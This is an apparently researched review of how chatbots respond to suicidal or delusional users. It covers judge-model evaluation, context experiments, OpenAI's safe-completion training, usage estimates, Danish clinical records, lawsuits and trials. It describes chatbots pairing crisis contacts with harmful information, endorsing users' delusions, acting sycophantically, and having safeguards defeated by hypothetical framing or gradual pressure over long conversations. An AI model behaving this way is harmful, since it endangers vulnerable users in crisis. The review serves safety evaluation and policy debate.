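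The suicide tests do somewhat better. Belli and colleagues report chance-corrected agreement of 0.77 among clinicians and at least as much between clinicians and the judge. *DistressBench* uses the majority decision of Claude Opus 4.8, Llama 4 Maverick and Gemini 3.1 Pro. This panel agreed with individual clinicians at a kappa of 0.732, while the clinicians agreed with one another at 0.640. That does not necessarily make the panel a better judge than a clinician, because a majority vote reduces the effect of individual errors, an advantage a single clinician lacks.

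Rein and colleagues chose their panel because it matched the clinicians best out of 455 combinations, which would tend to exaggerate its accuracy. To check for this, they tested the selection on conversations not used to make it, and agreement barely fell, to 0.726. A panel of three entirely different models also ranked the chatbots in almost the same order.

Llama 4 Maverick, the model used as judge, came last of the 25 as a chatbot and met only 20.2% of the items for recognising a crisis. It could still be a competent judge, because checking whether another chatbot's reply contains a particular element, with the question written out, is much easier than noticing the danger unprompted.

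Weilnhammer and Nour's preprint reports a correlation of 0.9 between the risk scores of two judges, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2. This makes it less likely that Claude's good results came from a Claude judge favouring its own family, but both judges could still be wrong, because models trained on similar text can make the same mistakes. The judge also separated conversations with known high and low risk almost perfectly, though such clear examples are easier to classify. Oxford's account of the published study reports that the judge agreed substantially with clinicians who read the same conversations, which is a more relevant check.

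A judge can also have high overall agreement with clinicians and still miss rare failures. If 5% of replies contain something dangerous, a judge that called every reply safe would agree with a perfect clinician 95% of the time but miss every dangerous reply. Its kappa on this item would be zero, but its average kappa across many kinds of item could still look acceptable. For facilitating information, the relevant figure is the share of dangerous replies that the judge catches.

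Measuring that share takes more than a spot check. If 5% of 650 conversations contained dangerous information and a judge caught four in five of those, it would miss about six or seven, scattered among more than 600 transcripts that it had passed. A clinician who read 100 of the passed transcripts at random would expect to find only one. Reading every passed transcript in which the user had asked for dangerous information would take less time and find far more of the missed cases.

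## Why a chatbot can give a crisis line and harmful information together

In the university's announcement, which Nauka w Polsce quotes, Marek Kotas says chatbots mix crisis contacts with dangerous information because they don't really understand the context of a conversation. He says they only try to predict which answer will most please the user or satisfy their maker's rules.

Researchers can test parts of this explanation. They can check whether a chatbot's replies change when the earlier conversation changes, ask the same question plainly and as a hypothetical, or compare models trained to be more or less agreeable. Reading the replies can't settle whether a chatbot "really" understands anything. The part about pleasing the user or satisfying the rules is also harder to disprove, because those two aims often conflict. Unless the explanation specifies which aim takes priority and when,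 it fits almost any reply.

### Replies do depend on the earlier conversation

In *“AI Psychosis” in Context*, Nicholls and colleagues tested how much the earlier conversation affects a chatbot's replies to a user with delusions. A researcher played Lee, a depressed and withdrawn man who comes to believe he lives in a computer simulation, in a 116-turn conversation with an early version of GPT-5. The team then gave five models the transcript as if each had written the chatbot's side. Each model answered 12 test messages with no history, again after the first 50 turns, and again after all 116. Each also answered four messages that made sense only with the full history, for a total of 200 replies across the five models.

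Human raters scored each reply from 0 to 3 on several behaviours, without knowing which model had written it. The risk score combined four behaviours, including accepting the delusion as true and advising the user to act on it. The safety score combined four others, including questioning the delusion and directing the user to outside support.

| Model | Score | No history | With history |
|---|---|---|---|
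| GPT-4o | Risk | 0.77 | 2.12 after 116 turns |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Risk | 0.90 | 2.08 after 116 turns |
| GPT-5.2 Instant | Safety | 1.71 | 2.71 after 50 turns |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Safety | 1.96 | 2.79 after 50 turns, 2.47 after 116 |

Grok 4.1 Fast, the fifth model, already had a risk score of 1.65 with no history at all.

The claim that chatbots miss the context is too strong, at least in the sense that researchers can test. GPT-5.2 cited Lee's earlier statements as grounds for concern. GPT-4o and Gemini also responded to the history, but they did so by adopting Lee's beliefs and vocabulary. A chatbot's replies can depend heavily on what the user said before and still be dangerous.

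### Referral and refusal as separate behaviours

One explanation for the Wroclaw result is that chatbots learn to refer people to help separately from learning to refuse dangerous requests. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) separately describes training ChatGPT to direct anyone who expresses suicidal intent to professional help and training it not to give self-harm instructions. Classifiers then block replies that break OpenAI's rules.

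The crisis line and the harmful information have different triggers. A user who has spent days describing a wish to die should trigger the referral. If the same user asks for harmful information through a hypothetical question, the question may not resemble the requests that the model learned to refuse, so the model answers it.

In *Lost in Delusion*, Aquilina, Nihalani and colleagues (2026) report a related gap. They simulated 4,200 conversations, each 16 turns long, between six models and 30 invented users. Each user had two versions that followed the same course, from casual talk to serious distress, with thoughts of suicide, self-harm or harming others in the last four turns. Only one version had a delusion, such as believing that the chatbot was a god-like being. Any consistent difference between the two sets of conversations should therefore come mainly from the delusion.

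When the researchers told the models to assess the user's distress before replying, the models rated it as moderate, the highest level in the simulation, in 94 to 100% of the last four turns if the user had no delusion and 88 to 99% if the user had one. But models that recognised distress did not always respond to it. OLMo 3 7B, a small open model, directed the user to support in 37.2% of those turns without a delusion and 8.3% with one. GPT-5.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 did not have this problem, and intervened more often when the user was delusional.

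The conversations without delusions are more relevant to suicide. In about a third of them, OLMo made no attempt to direct the user to support during the last four turns. Among the open models, 28% to 38% of emotionally validating replies in these conversations also endorsed a delusion or enabled harm. Few replies endorsed a delusion, so most of this overlap probably came from enabling harm. But that category includes failing to address a danger as well as giving information that facilitates harm.

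The experiment shows that a model can recognise distress without acting on it, as Nix also reported for crisis referrals. It doesn't directly show that a model can refer a user to help and still fail to refuse a harmful request. Some evidence suggests that referral and refusal usually go together. Petrova reports that in McBain's single-message test, chatbots that declined to answer often encouraged the user to call a hotline or speak to a friend or professional. In the experiment with Lee, the risk and safety scores correlated at −0.86, so replies with more protective elements generally had fewer harmful ones.

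That correlation weakens the explanation less than it seems to. The five models fell into a safe group and an unsafe group, and a large gap between groups can produce a strong correlation even if the scores are only loosely related within each model. There were also exceptions, such as when Lee proposed stopping his psychiatric medication. GPT-4o sensibly advised him to consult the prescriber but accepted his delusional reason for wanting to stop.

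Some engineers control a model's refusals separately from the rest of its reply. *ALTSTEER* (2026) presents a method for keeping the refusals in place while steering the rest of the reply toward explanations and safer alternatives.

### How an ordinary message becomes alarming

A safeguard may also fail because it gives too little weight to what the user said days before the latest message. Suppose a user never asks for information that is dangerous in itself. On Monday she writes that nothing has felt worthwhile for months. On Wednesday she says she would rather not wake up, and on Friday she says she has decided not to be here when her sister visits next month. On Saturday she asks for help writing a note on how to look after her cat, for someone who has never met it.

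The last message, read alone, looks like preparation for a holiday. After the week's disclosures, it suggests she is arranging for someone to take over when she is dead. A clinician would ask about suicide before helping with the note. The table shows the information that a typical set of safeguards would have on Saturday.

| Layer | What it processes | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| Filter for alarming words | Saturday's message | No match |
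| Classifier that scores single messages | Saturday's message | Low risk, so no crisis banner |
| Classifier that scores the whole chat | Every message in that chat | High risk, if the chat includes Friday |
| Model in a new chat without memory | Saturday's message | A helpful note about the cat |
| Model in one continuous chat | The whole week | A direct question about suicide, the note, or a referral and the note together |

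In the continuous chat, the model has all the information it needs, but it may still treat the note as a separate task. It could then add a crisis line in response to Friday's message and still write the note Saturday's message asked for. The note itself is harmless, but the model can respond the same way to a factual question whose answer would make a suicide attempt easier.

OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) acknowledges that a request that seems ordinary on its own can mean something very different after signs of distress. The company retrained ChatGPT to connect the two and introduced short safety notes that carry relevant facts from one chat to another. In its tests on suicide and self-harm, safe replies improved by 50% in long single conversations and by 39% across separate ones.

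OpenAI does not give the starting rates, but a rate can't exceed 100%. If "50%" means the rate of safe replies rose by half, it was at most 67% before the update, so ChatGPT had been failing at least a third of these cases. For separate conversations, the same reasoning gives a failure rate of at least 28%. OpenAI chose difficult cases, so ordinary users presumably encountered fewer failures. Still, the improvement is good evidence that earlier versions often missed the connection.

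The experiment with Lee supports part of this explanation. Without any conversation history, GPT-5.2 sometimes mistook delusional statements for philosophy or metaphor. It became much more protective when it had 50 turns of history.

Missing context can't explain every case, though. Arnaiz-Rodriguez and colleagues found replies that combined a caution with detailed instructions after a single message, so there was no earlier conversation to miss. Filters can also misclassify messages they do process. OpenAI says that when ChatGPT fails to block content it should have blocked, it is usually because a classifier rated the content as less serious than it was.

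A model may also have the context but need a prompt to use it. Aquilina and colleagues made four open models assess the user's distress before each reply. In conversations without delusions, the odds of a worse score for enabling harm fell by about 64%, but there was almost no improvement in conversations with delusions. The first result is encouraging for suicidal users without psychosis, but the researchers did not test whether the extra step still works when someone deliberately tries to get past a safeguard.

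### What happens in a long conversation

In August 2025, OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards work more reliably in short exchanges and that parts of a model's safety training may degrade as a conversation gets longer. In OpenAI's example, which closely resembles the Wroclaw result, ChatGPT might correctly suggest a hotline when a user first mentions suicidal intent, but after many messages it might give an answer that breaks OpenAI's rules.

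One likely mechanism is in-context learning, in which a model picks up patterns from the text it is given and continues them. A long, intimate conversation contains many examples of the chatbot agreeing, comforting and complying, and these may influence its next reply more than its training does. People who deliberately attack safeguards exploit this by starting with harmless requests and gradually building on the model's own replies. A user in crisis could weaken the safeguards in a similar way without intending to.

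*It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* describes a 40-turn OpenAI test of conversations about suicide and self-harm. The August 2025 version of GPT-5 gave fewer good replies as the conversation grew longer, while the October version remained more stable. The news site The Decoder reports that compliance with OpenAI's rules on suicide-related messages rose from 77% to 91%. OpenAI put its reliability in long, difficult conversations above 95%.

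The effect of a user's pressure on a chatbot is easy to mistake for the effect of a long conversation. In *The Slow Drift of Support*, Cheng, Kang and colleagues (2026) put 50 simulated patients in conversations of up to 20 turns with DeepSeek, Gemini and Grok. They recorded when each chatbot first crossed a boundary, most often by promising that everything would be fine. This happened at turn 9.2 on average with patients who followed a planned course, and at turn 4.6 with patients who adapted to the chatbot's replies and pressed on any weakness.

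Both kinds of patient eventually got similar numbers of violations, but the adaptive ones needed half as many turns. The planned conversations also began with everyday worries and became harder later, so a failure at turn nine may be due more to the difficulty of the ninth message than to the eight before it. Cheng and colleagues found significantly more violations in Chinese than in English, which is another reason to find out what language the Wroclaw conversations were in.

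In the experiment with Lee, whether a long conversation weakened a model's safeguards depended on the model. The same history increased the risk scores of GPT-4o and Gemini but increased the safety scores of GPT-5.2 and Claude. Length alone can't explain this, because all five models should then have become less safe as the history grew. Since the two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and GPT-5.2, changed in opposite directions, the company's admission in August 2025 may have been accurate for ChatGPT at that time but a poor guide to later versions.

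The experiment didn't fully isolate the effect of length either, because the content changed along with the number of turns. Lee's later messages were more grandiose, and the chatbot's later replies in the transcript included claims to be conscious. Nicholls and colleagues doubt that an equally long but unremarkable conversation would have done the same harm. The Wroclaw team could check this by replacing the first five days with equally long conversations about cooking and then asking the sixth-day questions. If the safeguards still failed as often, the distressing history could not have been responsible.

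A general decline doesn't fit ChatGPT's replies on the sixth day, because it was still giving crisis contacts in every conversation. If the week had weakened anything, it had weakened the refusals without affecting the referrals. That is possible only if refusals and referrals are at least partly separate.

We can infer only so much about suicide from a finding about delusions. Only one of the 16 messages sent on Lee's behalf expressed suicidal intent, in veiled terms, and the researchers used it only with the full conversation history. Some models did very badly. Grok endorsed the idea, and did so again in four of five repeat runs. But without replies to the same message with no history, we can't tell whether the long conversation caused these responses.

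The tasks also differ, because Lee wanted the chatbot to share a false belief and the Wroclaw researchers wanted facts. A model may have learned to question beliefs, but not to withhold facts, as a conversation becomes more disturbing. The Lee experiment makes it implausible that every chatbot becomes less safe with a longer history, whatever the subject. It can't show whether a longer history would make ChatGPT, DeepSeek or Replika safer or less safe with a suicidal user.

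### Training on approval

Developers train models partly on people's ratings, and people tend to like answers that agree with them, so a model can learn to agree even when the person is wrong. Aquilina and colleagues cite research showing this effect, including an experiment in which training models to be warmer made them endorse more false beliefs. The newsletter Platformer notes that developers generally train models to be agreeable, and that ChatGPT became sycophantic in April 2025.

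The Wroclaw team considers sycophancy part of the problem. According to Nauka w Polsce, it can mean confirming the negative beliefs of a person with depression. It could also lead a chatbot to give harmful information, for example by accepting a user's claim that a question is only hypothetical, even after a week of evidence to the contrary.

Flattery doesn't seem to be the main danger. Nicholls and colleagues scored praise of the user separately from acceptance of the user's beliefs. They found praise in some safe replies and none in several of the most harmful ones. In the worst cases, the model proceeded as if Lee's beliefs were true without saying that it agreed with him.

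Aquilina and colleagues similarly distinguished accepting a user's premises from validating the user's emotions. Long runs of replies that accepted the user's premises correlated with fewer attempts to direct the user to support in conversations with a delusion (−0.44), but with slightly more attempts in conversations without one (0.26). Runs of emotional validation correlated with fewer attempts in both groups. For a suicidal user who isn't psychotic, days of pure comfort may therefore be a better warning sign than acceptance of the user's beliefs. These are only correlations, and none of the simulated users tried to pass off a dangerous question as hypothetical.

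Sycophancy also doesn't easily explain the crisis contacts. Someone pressing for information probably doesn't want another hotline number, so a chatbot trained only to win approval would soon stop offering one. ChatGPT never stopped on the sixth day. Its training evidently rewarded something besides agreement, so the maker's rules are an essential part of Kotas's explanation.

### OpenAI's move from refusals to partial answers

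OpenAI previously trained its models either to comply fully with a request or to refuse it outright, depending on what the user seemed to intend. Two questions asking for the same information could therefore get opposite responses if only one sounded innocent. With GPT-5 in 2025, OpenAI replaced this approach with a method called safe completion. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes the method, which focuses training on whether the answer is safe and rewards the most helpful answer that stays within the limits.

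The model learns to choose among answering fully, giving only general guidance, and refusing with an explanation and alternatives. During training, each reply gets a safety score and a helpfulness score, both from 0 to 1, and the reward is their product. A reply with a severe violation gets a safety score of 0, so its reward is 0 however helpful it is. Helpfulness includes doing what the user asked and supporting the user's wellbeing, so giving a crisis line could plausibly raise the helpfulness score.

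Some invented numbers show how this could encourage a mixed reply. Suppose a partial answer to a risky question scores 0.7 for safety and 0.7 for helpfulness, for a reward of 0.49. Adding warm words and a crisis line raises its helpfulness to 0.9 and its reward to 0.63. A reply that withholds the information and offers only support scores 1 for safety and 0.6 for helpfulness, for a reward of 0.60, slightly less than the mixed reply.

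If the safety score reflects the user's suicidal history and drops to 0.3, the mixed reply scores only 0.27 and loses by a wide margin. The method therefore works only as well as the program that assigns the safety score. To penalise an answer that is dangerous because of something the user said five days earlier, that program would need to receive the earlier messages and weigh them properly.

Yuan and colleagues compared two models that differed only in whether they were trained on safe completions. The one that was gave safer answers when the user's purpose was unclear, and was about as safe as the other when the purpose was plainly malicious. According to OpenAI's *From hard refusals to safe-completions*, its remaining mistakes were also less severe. The roughly 9,000 test prompts came from real ChatGPT use and covered subjects such as crime, hate speech and private data. The paper doesn't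 list self-harm among the subjects, so these results may not apply to it.

The change could help a suicidal user because a general answer contains less that a person could act on than a detailed one, and a refusal with an explanation is less abrupt than one without. People who call crisis lines often improve during the call, and an unplanned disconnection can interrupt that improvement. However, *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* acknowledges that this does not prove any particular chatbot rule harmful.

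Partial answers may be riskier for suicide than for the subjects that shaped safe-completion training. An overview is of limited use to someone planning a complicated crime, who usually needs precise details. But a person who has thought about suicide only in general terms may need much less, and an overview could give them a new idea and something to ask about in the next message. The experiment with Lee hints at this problem. Nicholls and colleagues suggest that safe-completion training may be why GPT-5.2 was sometimes too permissive when it had no history.

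OpenAI's policy on wrongdoing says that if the user has clearly expressed an intent to cause harm, the model should refuse even general information that it would otherwise give. Applied to suicide, this rule would rule out a partial answer on the sixth day of the Wroclaw scenarios, provided that the model still had the earlier messages and did not disregard them because of the word "hypothetical".

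The six ChatGPT failures may also have differed in kind. If some responses contained only general information, ChatGPT may have been doing roughly what OpenAI trained it to do, and the Wroclaw researchers were applying a stricter standard for someone in crisis. If they contained specific details, ChatGPT broke OpenAI's own rules. Better training on the existing rules might prevent responses with specific details, but preventing the general ones would require OpenAI to change the rules.

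## Evidence from real users: usage data, health records, court cases, surveys and trials

Tests with simulated users, like the Wroclaw team's, can't show whether a chatbot's reply changed what a real person did. To show that, researchers need to know what would have happened to the same person, or to similar people, without the chatbot. Usage data, health records, lawsuits and surveys come from real users but lack this comparison. Randomised trials include it, but few have enrolled people who were suicidal.

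### A million disclosures a week

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users have conversations with explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent. The Australian Psychological Society's *ChatGPT sees one million users in mental distress* puts this at 1.2 million people, which implies about 800 million weekly users. By February 2026 ChatGPT had more than 900 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026). The same share of that total would be at least 1.35 million people, but OpenAI did not publish a new share with the new total.

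To get the estimate, OpenAI wrote detailed guides to what suicidal thoughts and plans look like in a conversation, had outside experts review them, and used a detection system to flag matching conversations. It also estimated that 0.05% of all messages contain explicit or implicit indicators of suicidal ideation or intent. This second figure includes vaguer signs than the first, but the two aren't directly comparable because it counts messages instead of people.

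OpenAI warns that these conversations are so rare that small differences in measurement can greatly change the result. A system sensitive enough to catch most of them will also flag some harmless ones. Suppose that 0.10% of users really disclosed a plan or intent in a given week and that the system found 80% of them. If it also wrongly flagged seven in every 10,000 other users, it would flag 0.15% of users in total, nearly half of them wrongly. A system that missed many veiled disclosures would instead push the estimate too low. OpenAI did not give error rates in its announcement or explain whether it corrected for them, so 1.2 million is best treated as an order-of-magnitude estimate.

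The estimate also covers only one week. The total for a year lies somewhere between 1.2 million, if the same people came back every week, and about 62 million, if every week brought entirely new people. OpenAI could narrow this range by publishing how many of these users return.

None of this measures harm, because OpenAI counted what users disclosed, and many of them would have had the same thoughts without ChatGPT. ChatGPT also has so many users that a death after long conversations with a chatbot is not by itself evidence that the chatbot contributed. Elbarbary and colleagues give the US suicide rate for 2022 as 14.2 deaths per 100,000 people. At that rate, about 128,000 out of 900 million ChatGPT users would die by suicide each year even if the chatbot affected nobody. Most users live outside the United States, so the real number will differ, but it is bound to be large, and some of those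 people will have told ChatGPT how they felt.

At this scale, even small failure rates matter. If 1% of 1.2 million people got a dangerous reply in a given week, that would be 12,000 people. OpenAI reports that its 2025 update cut undesired replies about suicide and self-harm by an estimated 65%, but it doesn't report the starting rate, so nobody outside the company can calculate the real number. Its definition of an undesired reply also covers much more than dangerous information, and the clinicians who rated replies on mental health, suicide and emotional reliance agreed with one another only 71 to 77% of the time.

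### Chatbots in the records of 54,000 Danish patients

Health records give more direct evidence of outcomes, because clinicians write down how their patients are doing. Three researchers in Denmark, Sidse Godske Olsen, Christian Jon Reinecke-Tellefsen and Søren Dinesen Østergaard, searched the psychiatric records of the Central Denmark Region, which serves about 1.4 million residents. Petrova (2026) reports in *AI and mental health* that the search covered nearly 54,000 patients treated between September 2022 and June 2025, and more than ten million clinical notes. They looked for "chatbot", "ChatGPT" and 20 common misspellings, which they got by asking ChatGPT how people mistype its name.

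They found 181 notes about 126 patients. Olsen and Reinecke-Tellefsen each read the notes separately and settled disagreements by discussion.

| What the notes described | Patients |
|---|---|
| Any mention of a chatbot | 126 |
| Potentially harmful consequences of use | 38 |
| Worsened delusions (among the 38) | 11 |
| Worsened suicidal thoughts, or questions about self-injury (among the 38) | 6 |
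| Calorie counting that worsened an eating disorder (among the 38) | 5 |
| Learning about symptoms, informal talk therapy or companionship | 32 |
| Help with practical tasks | 20 |

The six patients in the fourth row are the most relevant to suicide. The chatbot appeared to worsen suicidal thoughts in some of them. Others had asked it about ways to injure themselves, which may mean only that they were already getting worse. A note that a patient asked such a question doesn't show how the chatbot answered.

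The 38 patients are 0.07% of the 54,000 and 30% of the 126, but neither percentage is the risk of harm from using a chatbot. The first is reliable only if the notes mention every patient who had used one, and clinicians in the region did not routinely ask. Only about 0.2% of patients had a note on the subject. The second is probably too high, because clinicians have more reason to write about a chatbot that seems to have reinforced a delusion than about one that helped a patient plan the week.

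The study can't establish cause either, as the researchers emphasise in Neuroscience News' *Chatbots Can Worsen Delusions and Mania*. Østergaard thinks chatbots' tendency to validate users' beliefs contributes significantly to entrenching delusions. That is plausible, and some of the simulated tests support it. But someone whose psychosis is getting worse may also spend more time with a chatbot and write stranger things to it, and a note from one appointment may not show which change came first. Notes about potentially harmful use became more common over time, and Østergaard attributes part of that increase to greater staff awareness.

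The search would also have missed patients who used other brands, patients who told nobody, and anyone in crisis who never reached psychiatric care. Østergaard calls the 38 cases "the tip of the iceberg". He may well be right about harm, but for the same reasons the search would have missed an unknown number of people whom a chatbot helped.

Other clinical evidence has similar limits. *The Parallel Consultation*, a literature review, concludes that reports of psychosis during heavy chatbot use can suggest mechanisms but cannot establish that the conversations caused or worsened it. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* covers 119 articles and reports that dependent, compulsive use is correlated with mental health symptoms. Chatbots could be making people unwell, unwell people could be relying on chatbots, or both.

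### What the lawsuits allege and where they stand

A lawsuit can reveal one person's full conversations, which are missing from both OpenAI's statistics and the Danish notes. In August 2025, Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in San Francisco over the death of their 16-year-old son, Adam, that April. They allege that ChatGPT encouraged his suicidal thoughts, advised him about methods and discouraged him from telling his parents, according to Northeastern University's *For most mental health conditions, AI remains a liability, research finds*. They are suing for wrongful death, negligence and strict products liability, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide*. Strict products liability can make a company liable for a defective product even if it wasn't careless. The Raines also allege that OpenAI automatically blocks requests for copyrighted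 material but chose not to do the same for conversations about self-harm.

OpenAI denies responsibility. It told the court that ChatGPT had directed Adam to crisis resources and trusted people more than 100 times (MLex, *OpenAI answers US chatbot safety complaint from family of Adam Raine*, 2025). It also argued that he had misused ChatGPT, had a history of mental health problems and had ignored the chatbot's suggestions to seek help (Asianet Newsable, *OpenAI Pushes Back In Teen Suicide Lawsuit*). The family's lawyer called the response disturbing and said OpenAI had not answered the family's claims, including that it had rushed GPT-4o to market. According to The Decoder, OpenAI accuses the family of quoting selected chats and has given the court the full transcripts under seal.

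The 100 referrals are compatible with both OpenAI's account and the parents' account, because in the Wroclaw study ChatGPT gave crisis contacts even when it also gave dangerous information. The study can't show which account is right, since it covered different conversations and probably a different model. The sealed transcripts can show what ChatGPT wrote to Adam, but not what he would have done without it.

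OpenAI's misuse argument resembles an objection to the Wroclaw study, whose researchers were trying to get past the safeguards. In American product liability law, foreseeable misuse generally does not excuse a company. Tests in which a hypothetical question was enough to defeat a safeguard could therefore matter in later cases. They matter less in this case, because the dispute is about what OpenAI could have foreseen before Adam's death, and the Wroclaw team announced its results 19 months afterward.

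Many more suits followed. In February 2026 a judge agreed to coordinate 12 cases before one court in San Francisco, and paused them until a trial judge took over. MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026) describes all 12 as wrongful death cases, which seems too broad. The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) quotes the plaintiffs' motion, which discusses eight cases. Five of those involve a death, and the people who died were aged 16 to 48. National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026) lists the main allegations as reinforcing delusions, endorsing suicidal ideation and giving people information on how to harm themselves.

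Lawyers told the court in July that the number of chatbot harm suits could soon grow from about two dozen to 50 or more, and the litigation may last for years, according to Swift's *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward* (2026). In August, Judge Ethan Schulman approved a leadership team for the plaintiffs, MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026) reports. The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026) counted 33 coordinated suits on 1 December.

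Not all the suits allege the failure the Wroclaw team found. In one of the newest, a father in Lebanon is suing over the death of his 15-year-old son. He told KQED that conversations with ChatGPT about philosophy led the boy to believe that someone with his character was bound to suffer (*Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight*). If that is what happened, a filter for dangerous information would not have caught those conversations.

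State governments have also sued. Florida did so in June 2026, and the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia followed on 14 October. Bernard and Hendrix (2026) explain in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* that the October suits mainly accuse OpenAI of making unfounded claims of safety, especially to parents. The states cite promoting suicide, assisting with it and failing to discourage it as examples of harm. They also allege that OpenAI used sycophancy and imitations of human emotion to make users dependent. A claim about misleading the public depends largely on what OpenAI said and knew, so a state might win without proving that ChatGPT caused any particular death. The eight October suits share lawyers and long identical passages, so they are closer to one set of allegations than to eight independent ones.

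No court appears to have decided yet whether ChatGPT contributed to any of these deaths. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, an earlier case against another company, a federal judge allowed claims of defective design and failure to warn to proceed in May 2025 and left open whether a chatbot is legally a product. The two sides then settled before the court reached the merits, according to Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos Can Navigate Product Liability Claims*. Many of the OpenAI cases could also settle, which would leave the question of cause undecided. OpenAI has asked the public to reserve judgment because, it says, initial filings often leave out relevant circumstances.

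Even a verdict in a civil case would decide only whether the defendant's conduct probably contributed to one person's death. The people in these cases are also not a representative sample of ChatGPT's users. Families sue after something terrible has happened and they have found the conversations, so the cases leave out people whom a chatbot persuaded to call a crisis line. The cases also concern past versions of ChatGPT, whose safeguards have since changed. Northeastern University researchers reported in 2026 that most of the eight chatbots they tested withstood repeated attempts to get around their protections on suicide and self-harm, a much better result than the one in Wroclaw.

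### Who takes mental health problems to a chatbot

Two Polish surveys from 2026 suggest that using a chatbot for emotional or mental problems is now common, though both come from companies with a commercial interest in the results. ZnanyLekarz, a website for booking doctors, surveyed 3,600 people in July and August. WP Tech's *Sztuczna inteligencja a zdrowie psychiczne. Tu kończy się zaufanie Polaków* (2026) reports that more than a quarter had used AI for such a problem and another 23.9% had considered it. The medical website Kliniki.pl found that 33.3% had used it, more than had been in conventional psychotherapy. Kliniki.pl's own staff wrote the article reporting that survey, *AI zamiast terapeuty?* (2026), which appeared on DEON.pl.

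People who had used AI or considered it told ZnanyLekarz that they valued its low cost and being able to talk at any hour. Kliniki.pl also cites the rising price of psychotherapy, and adds that some people find it easier to discuss painful subjects anonymously. Someone who writes to a chatbot at night because they can't afford a therapist or can't reach one at that hour may have no better option, so it would be unrealistic to judge the chatbot's harm by comparing it with a good clinician.

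Figures from other countries are similar or higher. *Use of Generic Large Language Model Chatbots for Mental Health Issues*, a study at a German outpatient clinic, cites estimates of roughly 25% to 50% from Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States. Some of the variation arises because the American samples included only people who already used chatbots. For example, if 60% of adults used chatbots and half of those users discussed their mental health with one, the share of all adults would be 30%. The clinic study also notes that there are hardly any estimates for people in treatment, the group the Danish researchers were studying.

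Far fewer people, 3.6% of ZnanyLekarz's respondents, would turn to a chatbot first during severe anxiety. More would go to someone close to them or a specialist. Severe anxiety is different from a suicidal crisis, and people are poor at predicting what they would do in one. If the sample resembles the country, 3.6% would be about a million of Poland's roughly 30 million adults.

WP Tech also reports that 30.4% felt AI had encouraged them to talk to a specialist, presumably counting only people who had used it, since they made up only a little over a quarter of the whole sample. Another 17.3% considered the chatbot conversation sufficient. The first figure is one of the few pieces of evidence on whether referrals influence real people, but it is weak because those who felt encouraged did not necessarily make an appointment, and some might have made one anyway. ZnanyLekarz also makes money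 from appointments, and its head of patient care, Flavia Soccol, presents AI as something that can ease the first step toward a specialist.

A third of the people surveyed were already seeing a psychologist or psychiatrist before they turned to AI. If that is typical, chatbot users are more likely than other people to have a diagnosed problem. A simple comparison of the two groups would then make chatbots look harmful even if they had no effect.

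### Trials and reports of benefit

A randomised trial avoids this problem by assigning people to the chatbot by chance, so the groups start out alike on average. The best-known recent example tested Therabot, a therapy chatbot developed at Dartmouth College. In *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment* (2025), Heinz, Mackin and colleagues assigned 210 adults with symptoms of depression or anxiety, or at high risk of an eating disorder, either to four weeks with Therabot or to a waiting list. Symptoms improved more in the Therabot group. But the researchers excluded actively suicidal people, and staff monitored the conversations and stepped in when they had safety concerns. The trial therefore provides good evidence that a purpose-built, supervised chatbot can relieve some symptoms, but almost no evidence about how ChatGPT affects suicidal users.

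Much of the older evidence concerns a different technology. *Evaluating the Quality of Psychotherapy Conversational Agents* reports that studies suggest these chatbots help with common mental illnesses, but that information on their quality and safety is limited. It also says researchers have traditionally studied rule-based chatbots, which choose from scripted responses. *The use of chatbots as interventions for mental health conditions*, a review of earlier reviews, describes rule-based chatbots as following a decision tree. A chatbot that can only send sentences its designers have written can't improvise a dangerous answer days into a conversation, but it also can't respond to much that they didn't anticipate. Evidence of its benefits and safety therefore doesn't necessarily apply to a product that runs on a large language model.

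Some of the 11 studies that Elbarbary and colleagues reviewed included people at risk of suicide. Only one was a randomised trial, a pilot of a purpose-built program called Jaspr Health in hospital emergency departments. The program significantly improved the delivery of evidence-based care, and the reviewers rated the trial's methods as the strongest of the 11. Better care is worthwhile, but it doesn't show that the program reduced suicide attempts, which a pilot would be too small to measure. Patients in an emergency department also have clinicians nearby, unlike most people using ChatGPT at home.

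Another of the 11 studies evaluated a version of GPT-4 adapted to follow an established model of crisis intervention. The chatbot scored highly on all six measures, including emotional support, safety and the effectiveness of the intervention. This suggests that a language model can follow a clinical procedure for suicidal ideation if developers build it to do so. The study was not a randomised trial, so it can't show whether people did better than they would have without the chatbot.

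The most striking report of benefit concerns Replika, whose safeguards failed in eight of nine conversations in the Wroclaw study. In the survey of 1,006 student users, 3%, or about 30 people, said Replika had stopped their suicidal thoughts. Their accounts deserve to be taken as seriously as those of the patients in the Danish records. But Elbarbary and colleagues rated the survey as high concern for bias, and there are several reasons for caution.

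Everyone in the survey used Replika, so there was no comparison group. Suicidal thoughts often pass, and students who were talking to Replika when theirs did may have credited it with the change. Users it upset may have stopped using it before the survey and so been left out. The students used a version built on GPT-3, a much older language model than those in current chatbots.

The 3% is also a share of all the students, not just those who had been suicidal. If a tenth of the students had been suicidal, Replika would have helped about 30% of that group, by their own account, and if half had been, it would have helped 6%.

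The survey and the Wroclaw result can both be right. A companion chatbot could comfort many lonely people and still endanger the few who press it for dangerous information. Østergaard, who is more sceptical, told Neuroscience News that chatbots may have potential in psychotherapy, but that he was "not impressed by the trials conducted so far" and wanted the same rigour as for any other treatment.

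### People in crisis with and without a chatbot

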